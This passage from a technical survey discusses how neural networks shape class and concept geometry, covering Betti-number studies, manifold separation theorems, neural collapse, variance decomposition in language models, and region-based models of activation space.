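*Topology of deep neural networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) studied how layers change the number of pieces and holes in each class. It used Betti numbers, where β₀ counts connected pieces, β₁ counts holes like the one in a ring, and β₂ counts enclosed voids like the inside of a hollow ball. A continuous layer can't split a piece in two, but it can create and remove holes. For example, it can bend a strip until its ends meet, or flatten a ring into a segment.

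The researchers made three datasets with known Betti numbers. The first has nine disks that fit into nine holes in a larger disk, the second has nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and the third has nine nests, each with a ball inside a sphere inside a larger sphere. The architectures had four to ten layers, and the researchers trained at least 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture until the networks made no errors on the training data and almost none on new data. In all, they ran more than 10,000 experiments.

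In nearly every case, each class ended up as one piece without holes. In the ring data, each class went from nine pieces and nine holes to one piece with no holes. The first layers mostly changed distances, and the later ones changed the Betti numbers. Networks with fewer layers made most of these changes at the end. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) notes that narrow layers seemed to simplify the data faster than wide ones.

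Networks with ReLU simplified the data faster than networks with tanh, a smooth function that maps every number into the range between −1 and 1. Naitzat and colleagues argue that this is because ReLU can collapse a complicated region to a point, while tanh never gives two different numbers the same output and so preserves pieces and holes. They attribute the changes they still saw in tanh networks to rounding in computer arithmetic.

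Rounding is probably not the only reason. A layer's weighted sums can merge points before tanh acts on them, especially where a layer with 15 neurons feeds into one with two. The measurement also has limited resolution. Naitzat and colleagues linked each sampled point to its nearest neighbors (14 for the disks, 35 for the other datasets) and computed the Betti numbers from the resulting graph, so two pieces that move close together can become linked without touching. One of the paper's simplified illustrations shows a class going from one piece to two. A continuous layer can't split a connected piece, but sparse sampling can make it look split.

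The experiments suggest revising the claim that layers keep or sharpen the division of the data into pieces. These networks kept the two labels apart but merged the nine pieces within each label. If jets and biplanes formed separate pieces under the label "airplane", the same process would erase the distinction by the last layer. However, this evidence comes from small networks trained almost to perfection on two labels. Naitzat and colleagues also think no one can currently come close to determining the true topology of something like the set of cat images.

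### What training provably achieves

None of these measurements proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, will find weights that separate the manifolds. Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020), in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*, proved that it does in a special case. Each class is a smooth curve on a sphere, the two curves do not touch, and a ReLU network learns from random samples of both. With high probability, the trained network classifies every point of both curves correctly, including points that were not in the sample, if the following conditions hold:

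- The depth L is large enough for the geometry and density of the data. The requirement grows with the square of the curvature, but only with a power of the logarithm of the number of input axes.
- The width is a constant times L^99, multiplied by powers of logarithms.
- There are at least L^10 training examples.
- A "certificate" exists, which roughly means that the network's initial errors are of a kind that training removes quickly.

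The certificate comes from how very wide networks learn. Each training step changes the output at a point x according to the errors at the training points, weighted by their similarity to x. Two points are similar if changes to the weights that raise the output at one also raise it at the other. This similarity function, the neural tangent kernel, stays almost fixed during training if the network is wide enough. Some patterns of error then shrink quickly and others slowly. A certificate is a small function that the kernel maps approximately to the initial error. Such a function exists only if slowly shrinking patterns make up little of that error. Buchanan and colleagues constructed a certificate for one simple arrangement of two curves, if L is at least a constant divided by the angle between the curves at their closest approach.

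The conditions are far from practical. If the unspecified constants are around 1, a ten-layer network needs ten billion examples and at least 10^99 neurons per layer, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof is more useful for relating the shape of the manifolds to the resources needed to separate them. Closer or more sharply curved manifolds require more depth, and more depth requires more width and data. The proof relies on lazy training, in which the hidden layers hardly change. It therefore shows that training can separate two manifolds, but not that it does so by the gradual untangling that Cohen and colleagues measured.

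Low dimension and limited bending are not enough for such a guarantee. The hardness proof by Kiani and colleagues (see the background section) uses a curve that follows a Gray code. This is a list of all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length in which each string differs from the next in one place. With three digits, the curve visits the corners of a cube in the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. With 100 digits, it passes about 10^30 corners. The function to learn is a parity, which depends on whether a hidden subset of the digits contains an odd number of 1s. A guess that gets even one member of the subset wrong predicts the parity correctly only half the time, so a learner gets practically no sign that it is close.

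In their experiments, networks failed to learn such functions when the number of axes was large, even with fresh examples at every step. But networks learned easily from 1,000 examples on a ten-dimensional sphere, whatever the number of axes. So a one-dimensional curve can be much harder to learn from than a ten-dimensional surface.

The two theorems are consistent. A curve that passes exponentially many corners is exponentially long, so the data density is extremely low on at least part of it. The depth that Buchanan and colleagues require grows with a power of one over the lowest density, so it would be exponential too. Kiani and colleagues note that their positive result, for manifolds that a reasonable number of samples can cover, extends to manifolds with several disconnected pieces unless the number of pieces grows faster than any power of the number of axes.

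They place real images between the easy and hard cases because the images' dimension varies. Using a diffusion model, they estimated 66 dimensions for handwritten 1s, 120 for handwritten 2s, and between 125 and 596 for the classes of Fashion-MNIST. It remains an open question whether networks can provably learn from such data.

### Separable classes that are not clusters

Some degree of separability follows from accuracy. If a network classifies all its training images correctly, flat boundaries in its last feature space must separate the classes, so finding that they are separable gives no new information.

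With enough neurons, even meaningless classes are separable. A layer with 4,096 neurons can separate about 8,192 random points, so it can almost always separate 70 groups of 100 random points each, however the groups are labeled. Cohen and colleagues included their shuffled classes for this reason. High test accuracy rules out meaningless classes, because a boundary fitted to them would be right only half the time on new points.

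Test accuracy can be high even when there is no gap between classes. If activations fill a long rectangle evenly and the label changes halfway along, a flat boundary classifies every new example correctly, although the data are continuous across it. Even when there is a gap, the classes may not form compact clusters. Two parallel rods of length 100, placed side by side 1 apart, are easy to separate, but two random points on the same rod are on average 33 apart, while each point is only 1 away from the other rod. An algorithm that divides the points into two compact groups would cut both rods in half and put the neighboring halves together.

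Capacity is a stricter measure than success on one task, because the classes have to be separable under most random labelings. But it depends only on the convex hull of each class, so it can't show whether the activations for "airplane" form one cloud or two, such as one for jets and another for biplanes. Capacity is also lower when the centers of related classes, such as cats and dogs, lie close together, because a random labeling will often require a boundary between them. When Cohen and colleagues moved the class centers to random positions without changing the shapes of the manifolds, capacity increased. A network that groups its classes into animals and vehicles can therefore have a lower capacity than one that scatters them.

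## Whether concepts become tight clusters in feature space

Classes can be separable without forming compact clusters. But training usually continues after an image classifier has separated its training classes perfectly, and each class manifold keeps shrinking. In the limit, each class would become a single point in the last layer's feature space.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, gave this process its name. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, and continued long after the training error had practically reached zero. They found four properties that hold more and more closely as training goes on:

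1. Variability collapse: the activations of each class shrink towards the class mean.
2. Equal spacing: measured from the overall mean, the class means all have the same length, and the angle between any two of them is the same.
3. Alignment: the weights that the last layer uses to score a class point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. Nearest mean: the network chooses the class whose mean is closest to the activation.

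With three classes, equally spaced means form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a tetrahedron. With ten, the cosine between any two means, measured from the overall mean, is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. This is because the ten means, measured this way, add up to zero. If each has length 1, the squared length of their sum has ten terms equal to 1 and ninety equal to the cosine c, so 10 + 90c = 0. With C classes, the cosine is −1/(C − 1), which gives the largest angle that every pair of means can share.

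The last two properties largely follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues proved this for a last layer that either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin on its activations. For example, when the class means have equal length, the mean with the highest dot product with an activation is also the nearest to it.

The average cosine by itself is no evidence of equal spacing. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that any ten vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of −1/9. Suppose five of ten equal-length class means point in one direction and the other five in the opposite direction. Of the 45 pairs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of −1, so the average is −5/45, or −1/9, even though the means occupy only two points. In an earlier version of the paper, Abrahao had taken an average of −0.10 in language models as a sign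 of collapse. Papyan and colleagues' result does not depend on this average, because they also measured how much the cosines vary between pairs and how far each one is from −1/(C − 1), and both measures fell towards zero.

Most of these measurements use training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that activations for test images did not collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) mention that Tomer Galanti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, so the extent of collapse on new images is disputed. Papyan and colleagues found that the nearest-mean rule increasingly predicts a network's answers on test images, but this can happen even if the activations remain well spread out around the means.

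### When collapse is the best solution

Early explanations of collapse treated the last layer's activations as free variables that training can place anywhere, and showed that the best placement is collapsed. These models leave out the input data, so it was unclear how far they apply to real networks.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that the simplification is justified for two common architectures in which each block of layers adds a change to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose such a network has to multiply a number by 7.4, and training penalizes the sum of the squared weights. A single block needs a weight of 6.4, for a penalty of about 41. Ten blocks can each multiply by 1.22 with a weight of 0.22, for a total penalty of 0.49. With a hundred blocks, the total is 0.04. A deep enough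 network can therefore move every training example to wherever is best for the last layer with almost no penalty.

As a result, every set of weights that minimizes the training loss, including the penalty, is approximately collapsed. The distance from perfect collapse shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the depth. The theorem assumes balanced classes and a normalization step in every block. With one linear layer per block, the penalty can stay constant as depth increases. With two linear layers per block, as in standard transformers, the penalty on all layers but the last has to shrink with depth, and Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset for which collapse does not occur if that penalty stays constant.

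Training may never reach the lowest possible loss. But in experiments on images and movie reviews, with networks of 2 to 34 blocks trained in the usual way, features also collapsed more tightly in deeper networks.

### What collapse would mean for the hypothesis

Full collapse would shrink each class's cluster to a single point, equally far from all the others. Points are also the easiest case for manifold capacity. But the manifold inside each class would then have dimension zero, so last-layer activations would no longer vary with the slant or thickness of a handwritten 4, and jets and biplanes would have the same activation. Equal spacing would also remove information about which classes are similar, since cats would be as far from dogs as from trucks.

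Collapse would therefore support the idea of one cluster per label, but it would not show that a network preserves the structure of its data or that the data come in separate pieces. Even if a bridge of real inputs joins two classes, a network can map every training example to one end of the bridge or the other. Súkeník and colleagues require only that no two training images are identical, so their theorem also applies to balanced labels assigned at random. Yang and colleagues mention a random-label experiment by Zhihui Zhu and colleagues, which supports the view that labels alone determine the collapsed geometry.

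### Differences that survive within a class

Yang and colleagues tested whether collapse removes the structure inside a class. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five new labels. The activations collapsed into five clusters by the usual measures, but within each cluster the two original classes still formed separate subclusters.

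The usual measure of collapse can miss subclusters within a class, because it compares the variance within classes with the variance between them. Suppose the class means are 10 apart, and each class consists of two subclusters that are 0.1 apart and 0.01 wide. The variance within classes is then tiny compared with the variance between them, but the subclusters are ten times as far apart as they are wide.

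To see how much of the original labeling remained, the researchers split each of the five clusters in two without using the original labels. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighboring points together, and ran a standard clustering algorithm on the result. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to predict the ten recovered groups. It classified over 93% of test images correctly into the original ten classes, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. If the network had kept only the information in the five labels, no classifier could have done much better than 50%. The researchers did have to use the fact that each label covered two classes, and they chose the best way of matching the recovered groups to class names.

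The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. In a reverse experiment, the researchers randomly split each class into two labels. The activations first formed ten clusters, one for each original class, and the two halves of each class stayed relatively close through the end of training.

The subclusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and their strength depended on the learning rate and the weight penalty. Airplanes and dogs also look very different, and more similar classes can blend together. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100 classes, crabs mixed with lobsters, and bicycles mixed with motorcycles, though both stayed apart from buses and trains. Jets and biplanes resemble each other about as much as bicycles and motorcycles do, so a network trained on the label "airplane" could well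 mix them too.

The theory behind these results so far covers only a simple case. Yang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on two labels that each cover two Gaussian clusters, keeps all four clusters apart. The proof requires the number of examples to be far below the cube root of the number of input dimensions, which for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would mean far fewer than 15 images.

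Relations between classes appear early in training. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes into three broad groups (522 kinds of artifact, 398 kinds of animal and 80 others) and tracked how often networks trained on those classes chose one in the right group. Mistaking a beagle for a poodle counted as correct. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the data. With random groups of the same sizes, it took 64 passes, so the advantage comes from the meaning of the groups, not their small number.

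Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in feature space with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The correlation rose quickly over the first five passes through the training data, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training, and then began to fall. If the classes became equally spaced, the correlation would disappear, so the decline fits a gradual approach to collapse. However, the result depends on first reducing the activations to ten dimensions. With ordinary distances in the full feature space, the researchers could not see the classes moving apart as they expected.

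A much larger model kept differences within its classes as well as relations between them. Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *BIOCLIP 2*, trained an image model on 214 million pictures covering 952,257 taxa (species and other biological groups). They trained it to match each picture with text that gave its scientific classification but did not mention age or sex. The model still distinguished juveniles from adults and males from females, and it got better at this as the training data grew from 1 million to 214 million pictures.

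The differences within a species are nearly perpendicular to the differences between species. Gu and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The training loss depends on dot products between a picture's activation and the vectors that represent the species. A change perpendicular to all these vectors doesn't affect the dot products, so removing it wouldn't lower the loss. This explains why differences within a species can survive training, but not why they become clearer with more data.

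Near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence, because in 768 dimensions even a random direction has only about 0.4% of its squared length within the space spanned by three species means. The trends with more training data are more informative. The share of within-species variation in the species directions fell, and the gap between juveniles and adults grew relative to the spread within each group.

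### How language models divide their variance

Equal spacing of C classes requires at least C − 1 dimensions. A language model predicts the next token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, while activations in the Pythia language models have between 512 and 4,096 dimensions. The tokens therefore can't all be equally spaced, but each could have its own tight cluster, and broader categories of tokens could be equally spaced.

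Abrahao tested whether such clusters exist in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Abrahao ran the models on Wikipedia text, recorded activations from the second-to-last layer, and grouped them by the token that came next. The tokens were then sorted into ten categories with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each token's mean activation to the nearest of ten centers and updates the centers until they stop moving.

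The total variance of the activations is the sum of three parts:

- Within token: how much the activations before the same token differ from one context to another.
- Token identity: how much the token means differ from the mean of their category.
- Between categories: how much the category means differ from the overall mean.

For example, suppose four equally common tokens have means of −4, −2, 2 and 4 on a line, and the first two form one category and the last two another. The category means are −3 and 3, so the variance between categories is 9 and the variance between tokens within a category is 1. If the variance within each token is 90, the total is 100, so 90% of the variance is within tokens, 1% is between tokens of the same category and 9% is between categories.

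The table gives the measured shares for six of the models.

| Model | Within token | Token identity | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In all the models except GPT-2 XL, 79–91% of the variance was within tokens and 4–12% was between categories. Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on a single line. The shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and they hardly changed when the analysis covered about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500. Much larger models and models trained to follow instructions have not been measured.

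Categories that account for such a small share of the variance are not tight clusters. In the four-token example, two activations are typically 13.5 apart if they come from the same category and 14.8 apart if they come from different ones. But the categories don't necessarily overlap. If the variance of 90 were spread evenly over 1,000 directions, the standard deviation in each direction would be only 0.3, and a flat boundary would easily separate the categories, whose means are 6 apart.

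The categories also reflect only which token comes next. A text's topic or language may form clusters that this analysis treats as variation within tokens. The result is therefore evidence against tight clusters for categories of upcoming tokens, but it does not show whether other concepts form tight clusters.

### Clusters in a cloud without gaps

Clustering algorithms find clusters even where there are none. If a standard bell curve is cut in half at its center, each half has a variance of 0.36, compared with 1 for the whole curve, so 64% of the variance lies between the halves. A random split into two groups would put almost none of the variance between them. Comparing the halves with random groups therefore makes them look like real clusters, although the curve has no gap.

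Abrahao found this problem in a common measure of clustering in language models, the variance within clusters relative to the distance between them. Researchers compare its value for k-means clusters with its value for random groups. For frequent tokens, random groups scored 20 to 31 times higher than k-means clusters, but much of that gap also appeared in data without separate clusters. Gaussian clouds, which are multidimensional bell curves without gaps, gave ratios of 12 to 25 when their covariance (their spread in each direction) matched that of the real data. With the full vocabulary, the ratios were 703 to 865 for the models and 458 to 769 for the clouds. By this measure, the real activations were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as clustered as the clouds.

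This factor is a lower bound on the learned structure. If the activations do form clusters, the distances between the clusters add to the covariance and stretch the matching Gaussian cloud in the same directions, so the cloud already includes part of the real structure. Still, earlier claims that the clusters were hundreds of times tighter than chance clearly don't hold up.

The share of variance between categories also depends on k-means, so part of the 4–12% may come from the algorithm. As a check, Abrahao reports a qualitatively similar split for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, which don't depend on the activations. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem in their image experiment by checking the clusters they found against the original class labels. Random concepts can serve as similar controls in work on polytopes, the flat-sided regions into which some networks divide their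 activation space.

### Why a category of tokens cannot shrink to a point

Abrahao also proved that some spread within a category is unavoidable if the model uses context to choose between the category's tokens. Take a category with two tokens, "he" and "she". The model's preference depends on the difference between their scores, which is a weighted sum of the activation. If the preference changes from one context to another, the activation has to change as well. For two tokens, the result is

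D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²

Here D is the average squared distance of the category's activations from their mean, and q is the average probability of the first token, given that one of the two tokens comes next. I is the information that the context provides about which of them it is, and R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors.

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 90% in half the contexts and 10% in the other half. Then q is 0.5 and I is 0.37 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so the variance of the score difference must be at least 1.47. The score difference is 2.2 in one half of the contexts and −2.2 in the other, so its variance is 4.8.

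The floor is much weaker than the title *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* suggests. It is proved only for categories of two tokens and conjectured for larger ones. Abrahao expects the constant to be 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller for a category of about 500 tokens. Longer weight vectors also lower the floor. In 286 pairs of tokens from real models, the variance of the score difference was a median of 21 times its minimum, so the floor accounts for a small part of the spread.

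More importantly, the floor doesn't require any spread within a single token. One tight cluster for "he" and another for "she" would satisfy it. The floor therefore rules out a category collapsing to a point, but it doesn't explain why 79–91% of the variance is within tokens.

Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse in language pretraining, for the more direct reason that one context can have several continuations. The token "the" may be almost certain in one sentence and only slightly more likely than "a" in another. The model needs different activations in the two sentences to give these different probabilities, even if "the" comes next in both.

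The floor led Abrahao to measure how the spread of the token means within a category relates to the information that context provides about the choice of token. Across categories, the two were closely related, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.85 in four models whenever there were more than ten categories. The total variance within a category showed no consistent relation to this information. With parts of speech as categories, the information computed from one model also predicted the spread in another in all 12 ordered pairs, with a median correlation of 0.76. The relation is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of computing both quantities from the same model.

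### How clusters change during training

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained small transformers on three simple artificial languages and found that clusters based on meaning appear early and are later replaced by clusters based on labels alone. In the simplest language, each input consists of an ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct output is one of eight labels, one for each combination of two colors and four shapes. Nothing in the labels indicates that "red circle" and "red square" have anything in common.

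The researchers compared the similarities between activations with two predictions. In the first, similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the second, inputs are similar only if their labels are identical, as in neural collapse. After 30 passes through the 800 examples, the activations of the largest model closely matched the first prediction. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards the second. Similarity based on meaning also peaked early for the other two languages, one with a simple sentence pattern and one with a nested grammar. For the nested language, narrow models kept more of that structure to the end.

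Zhao and colleagues think this may explain the results on merged image classes, where structure based on meaning might also be temporary. But Yang and colleagues still found their subclusters after 1,000 training passes. If the subclusters eventually disappear, they do so well after ordinary training would have stopped.

Real language models follow a different course. Abrahao measured the share of variance that lies between categories throughout the training of the Pythia models. It started at about 3%, rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of six model sizes, it later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, as in the 160-million-parameter model, where it went from 6.5% to 11.4%. The largest model recovered only slightly, and Pythia-1B ended below its earlier values for reasons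 that are unclear.

OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, showed a similar pattern. Its share between categories was 0.2% before training, 20.1% after about 1 billion tokens, 8.3% after 21 billion, 12.4% after 1.3 trillion and 10.8% after 4 trillion. The results met three of the four criteria Abrahao had set before analyzing the trained checkpoints. For the fourth, a different measure of clustering changed in the predicted direction but by less than the required amount.

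The method could account for part of the recovery. Abrahao defined the categories by clustering the final model's activations, then applied them to all earlier stages. Categories chosen this way fit the final model best, which could raise its share even without a real recovery. But parts of speech, which don't favor any stage, also showed a recovery in OLMo-2, from a low of 5.0% to 8.4%. This makes a real recovery more likely, although its size remains uncertain.

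Differences between the artificial languages and real text could explain the different final arrangements. In the artificial languages, each input has exactly one correct output, and the models see the same examples thousands of times. In pretraining, some contexts have several plausible continuations, and most of the text is new to the model. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a model trains only on fresh data. Their theoretical work also suggests that the final arrangement depends on the architecture. In a simplified model that adds up word vectors, the activations end up arranged by label if the model rescales every sum to the same length, and stay arranged by meaning otherwise.

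## Activation space divided into local regions

Abrahao's ten token categories explain little of the variance in a language model's activations, but thousands of smaller regions might describe them much better. A model that divides activation space into such regions is the closest counterpart inside a network to the multi-manifold hypothesis. It assigns each activation mainly to one region, and each region has a center and a few directions along which its activations vary.

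### The mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such regions with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It treats each activation as the result of three random steps. The first picks region k with probability π_k. The second starts at the region's center μ_k and moves a random distance along each of its local directions, which are the columns of a matrix W_k. The third adds independent noise to every coordinate, with variances given by a diagonal matrix Ψ that all regions share. The density of activations is then

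p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, W₁W₁ᵀ + Ψ) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, W_K W_Kᵀ + Ψ)

where N(x; μ, C) is a multidimensional bell curve with center μ and covariance C. Training adjusts the centers, directions, noise and probabilities to make the observed activations as probable as possible. A region's "responsibility" for an activation is its term in this sum divided by the whole sum, and the activation belongs to the region with the largest share.

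Suppose two equally common regions in the plane have centers at (1, 2) and (9, 2). Region A has the local direction (3, 0), region B has (0, 3), and the noise variance is 1 in each coordinate. Region A then has a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and region B has the reverse. The point (6, 3) is closer to B's center, but A is elongated toward it. Measured in units of variance, its squared distance is 25/10 + 1/1 = 3.5 from A and 9/1 + 1/10 = 9.1 from B. A's density at the point is therefore e^((9.1 − 3.5)/2), or about 16, times B's, and A's responsibility for the point is 94%. An algorithm that uses only the distance to the centers, such as k-means, would assign the point to B.

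The model then estimates how far the point has moved along A's local direction:

z = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ)

Here this equals 3 × 5/(1 + 9) = 1.5, so the local offset is 1.5 × (3, 0) = (4.5, 0). The point (6, 3) splits into the center (1, 2), the offset (4.5, 0) and a remainder of (0.5, 1), which the model treats as noise. If a region has several local directions, only the subspace they span is meaningful, because rotating them within that subspace leaves the density unchanged.

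### What the regions contained

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations.

Some regions cover a broad theme. One in Llama contains movie genres, and moving an activation towards the region's center makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "romance" more likely. Its local directions separate fantasy, television and detective stories. Other regions are narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose local directions separate sports leagues from historic registers and political committees. Mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones. Most of Llama's regions stayed broad even in the largest mixtures, while Gemma's were more often tied to particular tokens.

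A language model did most of the labeling. Three people agreed perfectly with it and with each other on whether regions were broad or narrow. A different group, of graduate and doctoral students, judged whether local directions reflected meaning or syntax, and agreed with each other much less. Their average kappa was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the results about local directions are less certain.

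A region is usually smaller than a concept, so one concept often spans several regions. For example, happiness and surprise have separate regions within a larger neighborhood of emotions. Among 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbors, and 20% with all three. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to location, because the regions were not also compared with randomly chosen ones.

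### Comparisons with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation with many directions from one shared dictionary, while the mixture typically uses only a center and an offset. To compare how well the two isolate information, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that swaps parts of activations between prompts. For example, the part of the activation for Paris that supposedly encodes the continent is replaced with the corresponding part for Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia without changing the language it associates with the city. Another task concerns the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA uses the directions of greatest variance across all activations, and DAS uses labels to learn the subspace that carries the information.

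| Model | Information | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 70.6 | 74.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 56.8 | 57.0 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
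| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 57.6 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 65.6 | 74.3 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the sparse autoencoders on every task, but the researchers gave it an advantage by fitting new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions to the benchmark's own training data, whereas the sparse autoencoders were trained on general text. DAS does best on six of the eight tasks, by a wide margin on answer position.

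The scores also provide little evidence about whether the regions are real. On the three geographic tasks in Gemma, the mixture did about as well when it could use only the centers, but a factor analysis with a single region also matched the full mixture. The continent can therefore be described either by the region an activation is in or by its position along shared directions, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these descriptions. On answer position, a single region reached only about 35%, probably because it had too few directions. Shafran and colleagues take this result as evidence that local structure matters there, but PCA, which also has no regions, came close to the mixture in Gemma and beat it in Llama.

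In the steering test, the researchers moved an activation x part of the way to a region's center μ, replacing x with (1 − a)x + aμ, and let the model continue the words "I think that". Another language model rated how well the text matched the region's theme and how fluent it was. The median combined score was roughly twice that of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one of Llama's two layers did less well. The text was usually somewhat less fluent. Using more regions did not consistently improve the results. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labeled examples.

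In the paper's table, the sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately than the mixtures in only two of the four layers, although the text describes them as more accurate in every setting. In layer 6 of Gemma, for example, their mean squared error is 0.59, compared with 0.80 for the largest mixture, while in layer 8 of Llama it is 0.023, compared with 0.004. Representing each activation by its nearest k-means center gives errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixture's, so the local directions capture real structure. The mixture assigns a region even to an activation unlike anything in the training text, however badly it fits.

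### Telling a cluster from a curve

A mixture fitted to points on a circle would cut the circle into arcs, each with a center and a local direction, and the result could look much like a set of clusters. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare such shapes directly. Their method needs a label y for each activation, such as the day of the year on a scale from 0 to 1. Each candidate shape then fixes an ideal distance d between any two labels:

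- On a line, the distance is the difference between the labels, so January 1 and December 31 are 1 apart.
- On a circle, the distance is the length of the chord, so the same two days practically coincide and January 1 is 2 away from early July.
- In clusters, the distance is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise.

The method finds the linear projection W of the activations, usually to three dimensions, whose distances best match the ideal ones. It then computes the "stress" on activations that it did not use for the fit, summing over all pairs:

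S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

If every projected distance is 10% too long, S is 0.01. The researchers report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit.

Researchers tested how well seven shapes fitted model activations on prompts that describe three people and then ask about one of them. At the end of prompts that ask who did something first, calendar dates fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, and events of the 20th century fitted a semicircle. When the prompt instead asked who was born in a given season, the same dates fitted clusters best. These results held for instruction-tuned models from three families, including Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The logarithmic spacing may be an artifact, because the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

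The circle and the clusters are not direct alternatives in the season experiment, because its labels are the seasons and every candidate shape puts all the dates in one season at the same point. The shapes differ only in how they arrange the seasons, and "clusters" fit best because the seasons are about equally far apart. The good fit still shows that the activations have gaps, since no linear projection could send a continuous band to a few separate points. But it shows gaps only in the projected directions. For example, two long parallel rods project to two points when viewed end-on, although neither rod is compact.

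The candidate shapes often score close together, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to choose between them. Random labels fit much worse, with scores near 0.5 instead of 2.2 to 2.6 in one test, so the method doesn't find these shapes regardless of the labels. A high score doesn't guarantee accurate answers. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest circle score of the models but named the right person only 36% of the time, when guessing would give about 33%. In a Llama model that answered well, adding noise to just two of the projected dimensions reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses the information in these dimensions, but the test doesn't show whether the shape matters, because noise would destroy the information whatever its shape.

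### Polytopes and perpendicular hierarchies

Another proposal, by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, concerns how several categories are arranged relative to each other. A language model scores each possible next token y with the dot product of its last activation and a vector g(y). In their proposal, adding the vector for "animal" to an activation should make animals more likely without favoring dogs over eagles. The "animal" vector must therefore have the same dot product with g(y) for every animal token and, with a suitable choice of origin, a dot product of zero for all other tokens.

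In this theory, a set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one category vector at each corner. Hierarchies produce right angles. Every animal token extends equally far in the direction of the animal vector v_animal, and so does the mammal vector, since mammals are animals. What distinguishes mammals from other animals must then be perpendicular to the animal vector:

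v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

Park and colleagues tested this on more than 900 WordNet concepts, using Gemma and Llama 3. They first "whitened" the token vectors, transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.

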